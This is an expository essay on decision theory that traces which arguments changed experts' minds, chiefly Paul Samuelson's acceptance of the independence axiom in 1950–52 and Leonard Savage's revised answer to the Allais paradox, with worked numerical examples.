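# Which kinds of arguments have changed expert minds in decision theory

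## Decision theory, its kinds of argument, and how a change of mind can be shown

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a single person, should choose when the results of the choice are uncertain. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on it ask how a person's beliefs, wants and choices should fit together, not what people should want. The orthodox answer is expected utility theory, in which the agent weights the value of each possible result by its probability and chooses the act with the highest total. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern mathematical form in 1944, for gambles with known probabilities, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to cases where the agent has only her own degrees of belief.

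Experts have since criticized almost every part of the theory, and some have changed sides. Experiments on what people choose cannot by themselves settle what people ought to choose. So what kind of argument changes the mind of someone who already knows the subject? To answer that, we need to define some terms and treat the evidence carefully, because experts seldom leave a clear record of why they came to their views.

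### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her acts are the things she can do. The states are the facts outside her control that affect the result, here the weather. An outcome is the result of an act in a given state. She assigns a probability to each state and gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much she prefers it. The first two rows below come from the encyclopedia; the third, an umbrella that will not open, is added here to illustrate dominance.

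| Act | It rains (probability 0.6) | It stays dry (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet, free: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |
| Take a broken umbrella | wet, encumbered: −2 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 0.8 |

To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the products. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, so she should take it.

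Dominance reasoning does not require probabilities. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Taking the working umbrella dominates taking the broken one because it is better in rain and equally good in dry weather, so the walker can rule out the broken one without a forecast. Neither taking the working umbrella nor leaving it behind dominates the other, since each is better in one kind of weather.

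Utilities must show the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Suppose the walker gives 8 to being dry and free, 4 to being dry and encumbered, and 2 to getting wet. The order is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker should now leave it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, like the philosopher Frank Ramsey before them, measured the gaps with lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, and she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The method already assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, and that assumption needs a defence.

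Dominance reasoning can fail when the states are not independent of the acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who will have more fun if she does not study, whether she passes her exam or fails it. Not studying therefore seems to dominate, but studying makes passing more likely. Suppose a pass is worth 5 with fun and 1 without, and a failure is worth −2 with fun and −8 without. If her chance of passing is 90% with study and 20% without, studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has an expected value of −0.6.

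"Independent" here can mean that the act is no evidence about the state, as in evidential decision theory (EDT), or that the act has no influence on the state, as in causal decision theory (CDT). The two readings amount to the same thing for most everyday choices but differ in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a very reliable predictor. Philosophers have disagreed about this problem for more than fifty years.

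### Axioms, representation theorems and counterexamples

In decision theory, an axiom is a condition that a rational agent's preferences are supposed to satisfy. Transitivity, the simplest, requires that someone who finds Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, also finds Cardiff at least as good as Amsterdam. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other. This condition is more open to dispute than it looks. A sensible person asked whether it is better that two more people in the world learn to read or that two more reach the age of sixty might have no ranking, and might not be indifferent either.

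A representation theorem is a proof that connects such axioms with a decision rule. In the simplest one, which covers a finite set of options, the agent's preferences are complete and transitive exactly when each option can be given a number so that a preferred option always has a higher number. For the traveller, 3, 2 and 1 would work, and so would 100, 7 and 0. If her preferences ran in a circle, no numbers would work, because Cardiff's number would have to exceed Bangkok's, Bangkok's exceed Amsterdam's, and Amsterdam's exceed Cardiff's. The theorems behind expected utility have the same form but need more axioms. One of these is the much-disputed independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

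The mathematics alone does not establish any "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapting the philosopher Lyle Zynda's formulation, breaks the full argument into three premises. The first is that the axioms are genuine requirements of rationality. The second is that anyone who satisfies them can be described as maximising expected utility. The third is that this description is true of that person. Critics doubt the third premise because the same preferences also fit descriptions on which the person has stranger degrees of belief and follows some other rule. The theorem proves only the second premise, so a reader who dislikes the conclusion can still reject an axiom.

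A counterexample is a case in which a rule gives advice that seems wrong. Take the rule "maximise expected money". Bernoulli imagined a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, on sale for 9,000. Its expected payout is 10,000, so the rule implies that everybody should buy it. Bernoulli thought a rich man should buy it but a pauper should not. The example is a good one partly because it also supports his replacement rule, which is to maximise the expected worth of the money to the person receiving it. Each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. If 20,000 ducats are worth 100 to the pauper and 9,000 are worth 60, the ticket is worth only 50 to him, so he does better to keep his money.

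### Seven kinds of argument

Someone who appeals to a principle states a general condition and expects the reader to find it compelling. The economist Milton Friedman and Savage did this in 1952, when they predicted that a reader who considered their postulates would concede that the principle "is not one he would deliberately violate" (quoted in Zappia 2016, *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions*). The philosopher John Broome makes a bolder appeal for transitivity, which he takes to be part of the meaning of "better". If he is right, someone who judges A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A has misused the word.

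Redescription keeps the principle and changes how the options are described. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, and her preferences form a circle, which seems to violate transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome replies that if the comparison changes how she perceives the car, a full description of the option should mention it, and if it does not, it should not affect the car's desirability. Either way, transitivity survives. But if every felt difference earns a new description, no pattern of choice could violate the axiom, and the axiom stops guiding anyone. An arguer can also use redescription to dislodge a preference, by presenting the same choice in a new table in which the preference looks odd.

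Philosophers use counterexamples to challenge principles. Warren Quinn's self-torturer wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each imperceptibly more painful than the last. He receives $10,000 for each step up and can't go back down. Each step looks worth taking, but at the top he has $10 million, is in agony, and would rather be at 0. His preferences are intransitive, yet many readers don't find them foolish.

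An argument from a theorem moves the dispute to the axioms. Someone who is sure of each axiom but unsure about expected utility learns that she cannot keep both her confidence in the axioms and her doubts about the rule. The proof does not establish which she should give up.

Exploitability arguments point to a loss that the agent herself would regret. For example, an agent might hold A, find B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefer A to C. She should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then C plus a little money for A. This series of trades, called a money pump, leaves her with what she started with, less the money. The argument assumes that she will make each trade her preferences allow, considering the trades one at a time.

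A comparison of winnings is about who ends up richer. The oldest version relies on the law of large numbers. Over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average gain is almost certain to be close to the expected value, so maximising expected utility is a good long-run policy. But people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and real-life gambles are seldom independent. Winnings can also be a poor guide to whether a choice was good. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has an example with two buttons, "blonde" and "dark". Pressing the one that matches your hair colour pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" leaves a millionaire, but a dark-haired person would be wrong to copy them.

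Arguments from self-endorsement apply a decision rule to the choice among decision rules. Someone who gives far too much weight to the next hour may prefer, in the morning, to use a different rule for that evening's decisions. Her rule then fails by its own standard. Failing this test counts against a rule more than passing counts in its favor, because a bad rule could include a clause that ranks the rule above all others.

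### Reflective equilibrium

Most of these arguments rely on the reader's trust in a principle or firm judgement about a case. When the two conflict, philosophers usually hold that either may give way. Nelson Goodman took this view of logic in *The New Riddle of Induction*, where he argued that we justify an inference by showing that it follows valid rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. We amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we drop an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman granted that this justification is circular, but he called the circle virtuous.

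Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, applied the procedure to ethics and named its end point reflective equilibrium. He worked "from both ends", sometimes changing the principles and sometimes withdrawing a judgement. He treated even the firmest convictions, such as the injustice of religious intolerance, as "provisional fixed points". The procedure should use considered judgements, which a person makes when she is informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, in which a person tidies up the opinions she starts with, from a wide one, in which she also weighs rival principles and the arguments for them and may end up with a radically different view.

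Savage had described much the same procedure for decision theory in 1954. He wrote that someone who tentatively accepts a normative theory must look for situations where it seems to lead her astray. In each case, she must reflect and decide whether to keep her first impression or accept what the theory implies. If her judgment still conflicts with one of the theory's principles, she must abandon or modify that principle. The economist Daniel Ellsberg, a critic of Savage's axioms, admired this rule because it gave any reader a test that the theory could fail.

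Experts also disagreed about how much a persistent counterexample proves. Guala (2001), in *The logic of normative falsification*, argues that a controversy over what a rational decision is and how to justify a norm played a crucial part in making a famous counterexample by the economist Maurice Allais count as a refutation. Zappia draws on Guala's work to add that rejecting a normative theory also requires a rival theory that explains why the first one failed in the problem case, as Bernoulli's did.

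A known weakness of reflective equilibrium is that what people accept at the outset depends partly on temperament and upbringing, so two careful people can reach different conclusions. An expert can follow the method by giving up a judgement to save an axiom or by giving up the axiom to save the judgement, so a change of mind does not show that she moved towards the truth.

### Evidence that a mind changed

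The best evidence is a published statement in which an expert says she has changed her view and explains why. Savage gave one in 1954, when he wrote of reversing a preference among gambles, "I have corrected an error". But people have limited insight into the causes of their own beliefs, and an author describing a conversion will tend to pick the reason that reads best. The actual cause may have been some other pressure. Zappia mentions one from the 1960s, when abandoning Savage's axioms would have left decision theory without foundations because nobody had a replacement. That gave experts a motive to keep the theory, which they could easily have mistaken for a reason to believe it. A stated reason deserves more trust if the expert encountered the argument shortly before she changed her mind, and if she lost something by changing it.

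When an expert hasn't announced a change of mind, a historian can compare two of their publications, but inferring a change this way is riskier. In 1954 Ellsberg called the independence axiom "indubitably the most plausible" of those behind expected utility. In 1961 he wrote that many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's postulates in a certain class of situations. He did change his mind to some extent, but he could have held both views at once, because the first concerned gambles with known probabilities and the second chiefly concerned gambles without them.

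Private letters are the next best evidence. They are dated and often franker than print, though their writers still want to please or persuade the recipient. In May 1962 Ellsberg sent Savage a draft of his doctoral thesis and described it as "a 400-page letter to you, designed to change your mind". That shows what Ellsberg wanted, but it is no evidence of what Savage came to think. One party's account of a conversation, such as Ellsberg's report that Savage had reacted encouragingly to his examples in February 1958, is weaker evidence than a letter.

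Surveys can detect changes of mind that people never wrote about, but only if the same people answer twice. In a field of 100 experts, for example, 30 might hold some view. Over ten years, 30 of its opponents retire and are replaced by 30 newcomers, 20 of whom hold it. Support rises from 30 to 50 though nobody has changed their mind. Surveying the same people again avoids this problem, but those who answer twice may be unusual, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. Even a perfect survey of this kind seldom records which argument changed someone's mind.

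Replacement of this kind has been observed in the life sciences. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after an eminent researcher died prematurely, the researcher's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders' papers drew on different literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, so the field changed because different people were writing in it. This does not show that older experts cannot be persuaded. According to Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), they are not notably worse than younger colleagues at accepting revolutionary ideas. We can only guess whether decision theory behaves like the life sciences, but when a view becomes more popular there, it still needs to be checked whether experts changed their minds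 or were replaced.

Selection into the specialty causes a similar confusion. Specialists may favour a theory more than their colleagues do because studying the arguments convinced them, or because students who found the theory absurd chose other specialties. A researcher cannot tell which from a single poll, and would need to know what the specialists thought before they specialised.

Changes in textbooks and research practice are the weakest evidence that individual experts changed their minds. Ellsberg's 1961 paper is now standard textbook material, and Zappia counted 488 works citing it in 2015 alone. But economists developed the alternatives to expected utility mainly to describe how people do choose, and according to Zappia, expected utility's standing as a theory of how people should choose remained largely intact until at least the early 1990s. Neglect of an argument is just as hard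 to interpret. Economists mostly dropped Ellsberg's problem after a short exchange in the early 1960s, and the economist Mark Machina's explanation is that they lacked the tools to address it.

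## How Paul Samuelson came to accept expected utility, 1950–1952

The best-documented change of mind in decision theory is Paul Samuelson's. Between mid-April and early May 1950, Samuelson, an economist at MIT, wrote three papers attacking the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern had given for expected utility. By 1952 he was defending the theory at a conference in Paris and in the journal *Econometrica*. Moscati (2016), in *How economists came to accept expected utility theory*, reconstructs the change from letters that Samuelson exchanged between May and September 1950 with Savage, Friedman and Jacob Marschak, a leading member of the Cowles Commission, an economic research institute then in Chicago. All three correspondents already supported the theory, so agreeing with them meant giving up a position Samuelson had just defended in writing.

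### Samuelson's objections

Economists in 1950 generally treated utility as a ranking. The basket of goods a consumer prefers gets the higher number, but the size of the gap between the numbers means nothing. In expected utility theory, the size of the gap matters too. According to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, Samuelson and the economist William Baumol both condemned the theory for this reason. It seemed to them to revive the idea of measurable satisfaction, which Vilfredo Pareto had taught economists to do without.

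Samuelson also objected to adding utilities together. Some goods are complements, such as a left and a right shoe, which are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In his 1940 doctoral thesis, Samuelson had worked out that the values of three or more goods add up only if the rate at which a consumer would trade any two of them does not depend on how much she has of the others. Few real consumers meet this condition. Expected utility adds values across possible outcomes much as a consumer who meets it adds them across goods, and Samuelson questioned why a rational person should value her possible outcomes separately. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a blog summary of Moscati's article, reports that he thought of the theory as a simple approximation, like the assumption that people discount the future at a constant rate.

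### The missing axiom

The assumption that makes the adding legitimate is the independence axiom. Let P, P′ and Q be lotteries, and let λ be a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q gives the agent P with probability λ and Q otherwise. Writing ≻ for "is strictly preferred to", the axiom is:

if P ≻ P′, then λP + (1 − λ)Q ≻ λP′ + (1 − λ)Q.

Versions with indifference or weak preference in place of ≻ are equivalent to this one, given the usual conditions of ordering and continuity.

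Von Neumann and Morgenstern never listed the independence axiom, which confused their readers for years. Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that the axiom was implicit in how von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed lotteries. They mixed whole classes rather than individual lotteries, with each class containing all the lotteries that the agent finds equally good. That makes sense only if replacing P in a mixture with an equally good P′ leaves the mixture equally good, which is the indifference version of independence. They compared the operation to adding masses. Physicists know from measurement that swapping one of two objects on a scale for another of the same mass leaves the total unchanged, but nobody had comparable evidence about lotteries.

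Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation spotted the hidden assumption in a 1949 memo, but few people noticed. Marschak and the mathematician John Nash each stated the axiom explicitly in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and Edmond Malinvaud explained in print in 1952 why it had been missing. Samuelson later credited Marschak with first pointing the axiom out to him, in 1950. The quarrel in the letters was therefore partly about what the theory assumed, not just whether a rational person must accept it.

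### Which arguments failed and which worked

Friedman and Savage had published a defence of expected utility in 1948 that tried to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, even though insurance costs more than the average loss it covers and a ticket costs more than the average prize. If every extra dollar were worth less than the last, these people would insure but never buy the tickets. Friedman and Savage proposed that the value of an extra dollar falls over one range of wealth and rises over a higher one. For example, let wealth of 0, 85, 90, 100 and 590 have utilities of 0, 95, 97, 100 and 500. Someone who owns 100 will then pay 15 to insure against a 10% risk of losing everything, because her utility with insurance is 95 and her expected utility without it is 0.9 × 100 = 90. She will also pay 10 for a 1% chance of winning 500, because 0.99 × 97 + 0.01 × 500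 is about 101, which is more than the 100 she has without the ticket.

Samuelson was unimpressed and replied that "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal", contrasting a novelist who gambled compulsively with a founder of probability theory. I think he was right about this argument's force, because a curve drawn to fit what people do gives a sceptic no reason to think that rational people must do it.

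Samuelson also showed Savage that a claim he had made with Friedman in 1948 was wrong. They had claimed that expected utility follows from a weaker condition than independence, which says that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one. Savage credited Samuelson with the correction in a footnote in 1951. A diagram of Marschak's shows how the two conditions differ. Each lottery over three prizes is a point, with the chance of the worst prize on the horizontal axis and the chance of the best prize on the vertical axis, and lines join the lotteries that the agent finds equally good. The weaker condition makes these lines straight. Independence also makes them parallel, so the agent trades one chance for the other at the same rate everywhere. If the prizes have utilities of 0, 6 and 9, for example, she accepts one more percentage point of the worst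 prize in return for two more points of the best, both at the expense of the middle prize. Under the weaker condition, that rate can change from one line to the next.

Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage first won Samuelson over with a book-making argument, which tries to show that someone who violates the independence axiom will accept bets that leave her worse off whatever happens. In the summer of 1950, Samuelson found a different argument that he thought more convincing. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), he recalled "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'", after which he concluded that there was much to be said for the axiom. Goods in the same basket can complement each other, as a left shoe and a right shoe do, but a lottery pays only one of its prizes, so the prizes cannot complement each other.

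The HET Website illustrates the point with two travel agencies. One offers an 80% chance of a ticket to Paris and the other an 80% chance of a ticket to London, and both give vouchers for London theatres otherwise. A customer who gets the vouchers gets no ticket, so someone who prefers Paris should still choose the first agency, even though the vouchers seem to favour the second. But if both agencies offer a film set in Paris instead of the vouchers, a customer who had hoped for the Paris trip may spend the film regretting that she missed it, while a customer of the London agency enjoys it. The trip and the film then interact although nobody receives both. A defender of independence can redescribe the prize as "the film after missing Paris", but redescribing prizes too freely would empty the independence axiom of content, just as it would empty transitivity.

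The words that Samuelson brooded over contained an argument already in print. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had written in their book that the alternatives in a mixture are mutually exclusive, "so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". Marschak used the same argument in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?* (1951), a paper for a Berkeley symposium held in the summer of 1950.

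*Samuelson & Expected Utility* places the turning point elsewhere, in a sentence from a letter Savage wrote in 1950. Savage argued that if the consequence of action I is not preferred to that of action II in any possible event, and the consequence of II is preferred in some possible event, then "any sane preferer would prefer II to I". The accounts are compatible up to a point, since accepting a set of bets that loses in every event is the clearest violation of Savage's principle, and the point about mutually exclusive prizes answers the worry about complements. But they disagree about which argument did most to persuade Samuelson. His own statement deserves considerable weight because he published it within about two years of the events, but by then he was trying to persuade other economists and may have chosen the reason he expected to convince them.

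### From dominance to independence

Savage's sentence reads like the dominance principle, which almost everyone accepts. To derive the independence axiom from it, suppose that an agent prefers P to P′ and that a coin lands heads with probability λ. On heads, action I gives her P′ and action II gives her P. On tails, both give her Q. She prefers the consequence of II on heads, and the consequences are the same on tails, so a sane agent chooses II. Since II is the mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q and I is the mixture λP′ + (1 − λ)Q, this is the preference that the independence axiom requires.

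The derivation treats P and P′ as consequences, although they may be lotteries that have not yet been drawn. It fails if a consequence has to be a final outcome. Rank-dependent utility, a rival theory John Quiggin introduced in 1982, shows why. A rank-dependent agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by an increasing function of the chance of doing at least that well. In this example, the function is the square of the chance, which makes the agent cautious, and the utilities of nothing, a small prize and a large prize are 0, 6 and 9.

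She first chooses between the small prize for certain and a wheel that pays the large prize 80% of the time. The small prize scores 6 and the wheel scores 0.8² × 9 = 5.76, so she takes the small prize. Now someone tosses a fair coin. On tails she gets the large prize whatever she chose. On heads she gets the small prize or a spin of the wheel, whichever she chose.

| Event | Probability | Small prize on heads | Wheel on heads |
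|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.5 | large prize: 9 | large prize: 9 |
| Heads, and the wheel would win | 0.4 | small prize: 6 | large prize: 9 |
| Heads, and the wheel would lose | 0.1 | small prize: 6 | nothing: 0 |

The small prize now scores 6 + 0.5² × 3 = 6.75. The wheel gives her a 90% chance of the large prize and scores 0.9² × 9 = 7.29, so she switches to it. This switch violates independence but not dominance over final outcomes, because the wheel is better in the second row and worse in the third. She will never violate that kind of dominance, since improving an outcome in any row always raises an act's score. If "consequence" in Savage's sentence means a final outcome, she counts as a sane preferer.

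Her choices do violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires her to ignore the tails row, where the two acts agree. If tails paid nothing on both acts, the small prize would score 1.5 and the wheel 1.44, and she would choose the small prize again, so the common row affects her choice. Samuelson called his axiom simply a version of the sure-thing principle, and Fishburn and Wakker prove the two equivalent for lotteries with known probabilities. But the principle is much stronger than dominance, and according to Fishburn and Wakker, some authors cite a page of Savage's from 1951 as a statement of the sure-thing principle when it describes only dominance.

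Even someone who lets lotteries count as consequences needs two more assumptions to derive independence. The first is that an agent should judge a two-stage gamble only by the overall chances of its final outcomes. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests moving the whole dispute over independence to this assumption and to transitivity. The second is that she ranks two lotteries, P and P′, the same way whether she is offered them outright or only if a coin lands heads. Fishburn and Wakker mention the difficulty of treating the outright and conditional offers as the same as one reason why a derivation that Friedman and Savage published in 1952 is not entirely rigorous.

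The reading that Savage needed has some merit. Once the coin has landed heads, the large prize on tails is gone and the agent faces the same choice as before, so it is hard to see why a prize she can no longer win should affect it. The rank-dependent agent can answer that she is choosing before the toss, when she cares about the whole spread of risks, including her chance of ending up with nothing. Samuelson's argument from mutually exclusive prizes does not refute her, since she knows that she will get only one prize. It does show why the comparison with shoes fails. That comparison was his own reason for doubt, which may be why he found the argument so persuasive.

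### Savage's new reasons and Baumol's acceptance

Savage supported expected utility both before and after the letters, but Moscati found that he revised his reasons for doing so. Savage's papers with Friedman suggest the same change. In 1948 they had argued mainly that the theory could account for insurance and gambling. In 1952 they based it on a principle whose intuitive appeal they believed to be "practically unique among maxims for wise action in the face of uncertainty". By then Savage had turned independence into the sure-thing principle. He later explained it with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrat won. The businessman should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. So the exchange moved both men towards the same argument, Samuelson from opposition and Savage from a defence that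 had failed to persuade Samuelson.

Baumol took longer to accept expected utility. Moscati's *Measuring Utility* (2018) includes him among five economists whose views changed in the correspondence, but he still criticised the theory in print in 1951 and accepted it only in a 1958 article, whose argument was about measurement. Econlib quotes him as promising to show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's index is "just an ordinal measure" in the sense that mattered to older economists. The differences between the numbers for single outcomes do have to be meaningful, but those numbers come from the agent's ranking of lotteries, and any other numbers that keep the lotteries in the same order describe that ranking equally well. For example, if two lotteries score 4 and 5, replacing those scores with 16 and 25 gives the same information. The theory therefore doesn't require the assumption that the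 agent feels a measurable quantity of satisfaction.

Baumol and Samuelson each dropped an objection after deciding that it misread the theory, but their objections differed, and so did the replies. Baumol's point about measurement does not support the independence axiom, and a critic of the axiom could accept all of it. Moscati reports that between 1952 and 1955 Friedman, Savage, Ellsberg and others argued that measuring utility only means assigning numbers by a definite procedure, in a way that helps economists predict choices, and that this view quickly became standard. By 1958, Baumol may have been joining a consensus.

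### Why other economists followed

According to Moscati, expected utility theory became the mainstream model of choice under risk in 1952. That May, Samuelson, Savage, Friedman and Marschak defended it in Paris against Maurice Allais, whose counterexample to independence later became famous, and in October *Econometrica* published a symposium on it. Very few economists had taken part in the private argument that converted Samuelson. Historians explain the rest of the profession's acceptance more by institutions and by what economists wanted from a theory.

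*Uncertainty goes mainstream* stresses the role of the Cowles Commission, where Savage presented his work in 1949, five years before his book appeared. Tjalling Koopmans, who directed the commission after Marschak, held up Savage's theory as an example of what axioms could do for economics, and in 1957 he described its basis as "postulates that seem unobjectionable". The article acknowledges that the archival evidence for Koopmans's influence is scattered, but that evidence suggests that many economists met the axioms as part of a larger programme to make economics mathematical, and had reasons to welcome the programme whatever they thought of the independence axiom.

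Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, finds the success of Savage's 1954 book harder to explain. Savage had tried to give the traditional methods of statistics a new foundation, and he acknowledged that he had failed. Economists nevertheless took his theory as their definition of rational behaviour. Giocoli tentatively attributes this to economists' existing view of rationality as consistency, which Savage's axioms require, and to the rapid changes in American business schools after the war. Experiments in the 1950s and early 1960s that measured people's utility for small sums also gave some reassurance. The researchers concluded that expected utility was roughly right as a description of behaviour, but later experiments undermined that conclusion.

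Samuelson continued to accept expected utility. In a later paper, *Risk and Uncertainty*, he used it to correct other people's intuition that repeating an unacceptable gamble can make it acceptable. He argued that no sequence of bets is acceptable if each single bet in it is unacceptable, and he called this "a basic theorem".

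## Leonard Savage's revised answer to the Allais paradox

Over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais asked Savage to choose between some imaginary gambles. Savage's choices broke one of his own axioms, and no one who maximises expected utility could have made them. He later changed one of the choices and kept the axiom. Allais continued to think that a rational person could make the original choices.

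### The two choices

Savage later restated the gambles in dollars. The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. Savage's explanation was that when people can have a large fortune for certain, a chance of a very large one does not make up for even a small risk of getting nothing. In Gambles 3 and 4, the chances of winning are nearly the same, so people choose the bigger prize.

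To see why no utility function fits these answers, let u(0), u(500) and u(2500) be the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

u(500) > 0.10 u(2500) + 0.89 u(500) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(500) from both sides gives

0.11 u(500) > 0.10 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0).

If she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

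0.10 u(2500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(500) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) gives

0.10 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(500),

which contradicts the earlier result. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $500,000 a utility of 1, for example, Gamble 1 is better only if $2,500,000 is worth less than 1.1, and Gamble 4 is better only if it is worth more than 1.1. Bernoulli's idea that each further ducat is worth less to a rich man therefore cannot explain the pattern.

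### Lunch in Paris

The conference ran from 12 to 17 May. Nearly all the Americans there defended expected utility, and most of the criticism came from three Frenchmen, Allais, Massé and Morlat. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that the published discussions never mention the paradox. Historians believe that Allais first tried it on Savage during a break in the conference, and he wrote it up that summer. His more abstract arguments in the sessions had not persuaded Savage or Samuelson, and Mongin suggests that he turned to counterexamples as a last resort.

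Savage wrote in his 1954 book that he had "immediately expressed preference" for Gambles 1 and 4 and still felt "an intuitive attraction" to those answers. It is not clear when he changed his mind. *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) traces a correspondence in which Savage asked Allais for comments on his manuscript in December 1951 and more or less closed the discussion in March 1953.

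### The hundred tickets

Savage changed his answer after picturing the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, Savage wins the same amount with Gamble 1 as with Gamble 2, and the same amount with Gamble 3 as with Gamble 4. He therefore looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. In both cases he had to decide whether to give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he would keep the $500,000, so he now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

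This reasoning uses the sure-thing principle. As Savage stated it, if a person would not prefer act f to act g whether he knew that an event had happened or knew that it had not, then he does not prefer f to g. If he would also definitely prefer g in one of the two cases, and does not consider that case virtually impossible, then he definitely prefers g. Savage used this informal principle to support a formal axiom, P2, which requires that the choice between two acts not depend on consequences they share. Replacing the shared $500,000 prize on tickets 12 to 100 with $0 turns the first choice into the second, so choosing Gambles 1 and 4 violates P2.

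Savage wrote that by reversing his preference between Gambles 3 and 4 he had "corrected an error". He acknowledged that preferences, being subjective, cannot be wrong in one important sense, but gave an example of a "more subtle" sense in which they can. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

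### Testing the argument

*On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that the sure-thing principle only requires the two answers to match, so it did not determine which one Savage should change. He could equally have switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and someone who would risk $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000 should do so. Savage attributed his choice of which answer to change to his "purely personal taste". He also had a motive for accepting the argument, because his book was built on the principle. Unlike Samuelson's change of mind, Savage's protected his own theory, so it is weaker evidence that the argument is good, even if he reported it honestly.

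In 1972 Ole Hagen, who later edited a book on the paradox with Allais, objected that the ticket table is only one way to set up the gambles. Gamble 4 could pay out on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. The chance of winning would be the same, but ignoring the tickets on which the options agree would no longer make the two choices identical. Mongin considers Savage's argument specious for this reason, and Allais adopted the objection when he finally replied in 1979.

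Hagen's rearrangement would matter to someone prone to regret. In regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, people mind missing a prize that the other option would have paid. Suppose that nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities of 0, 10 and 12, and that a person's regret on each ticket is the square of the utility she missed. With Savage's tickets, if she chooses Gamble 3 she misses 2 units of utility on each of ten tickets, for a total regret of 40. If she chooses Gamble 4 she misses 10 units on ticket 1, for a total of 100, so she prefers Gamble 3. With Hagen's tickets, she misses 12 units on each of ten tickets with Gamble 3, for a total of 1,440, and 10 units on each of eleven tickets with Gamble 4, for a total of 1,100, so she prefers Gamble 4. She prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 under either arrangement, so with Hagen's tickets she gives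 the answers that Savage first gave.

But someone who cares only about the prizes and their probabilities cannot use Hagen's objection, because she considers both versions of Gamble 4 equally good. If Savage's table persuades her that Gamble 3 is better than one version, then by transitivity she must also consider it better than the other. Allais had described the gambles only by their prizes and probabilities, so to defend the original answers he had to reject the sure-thing principle itself.

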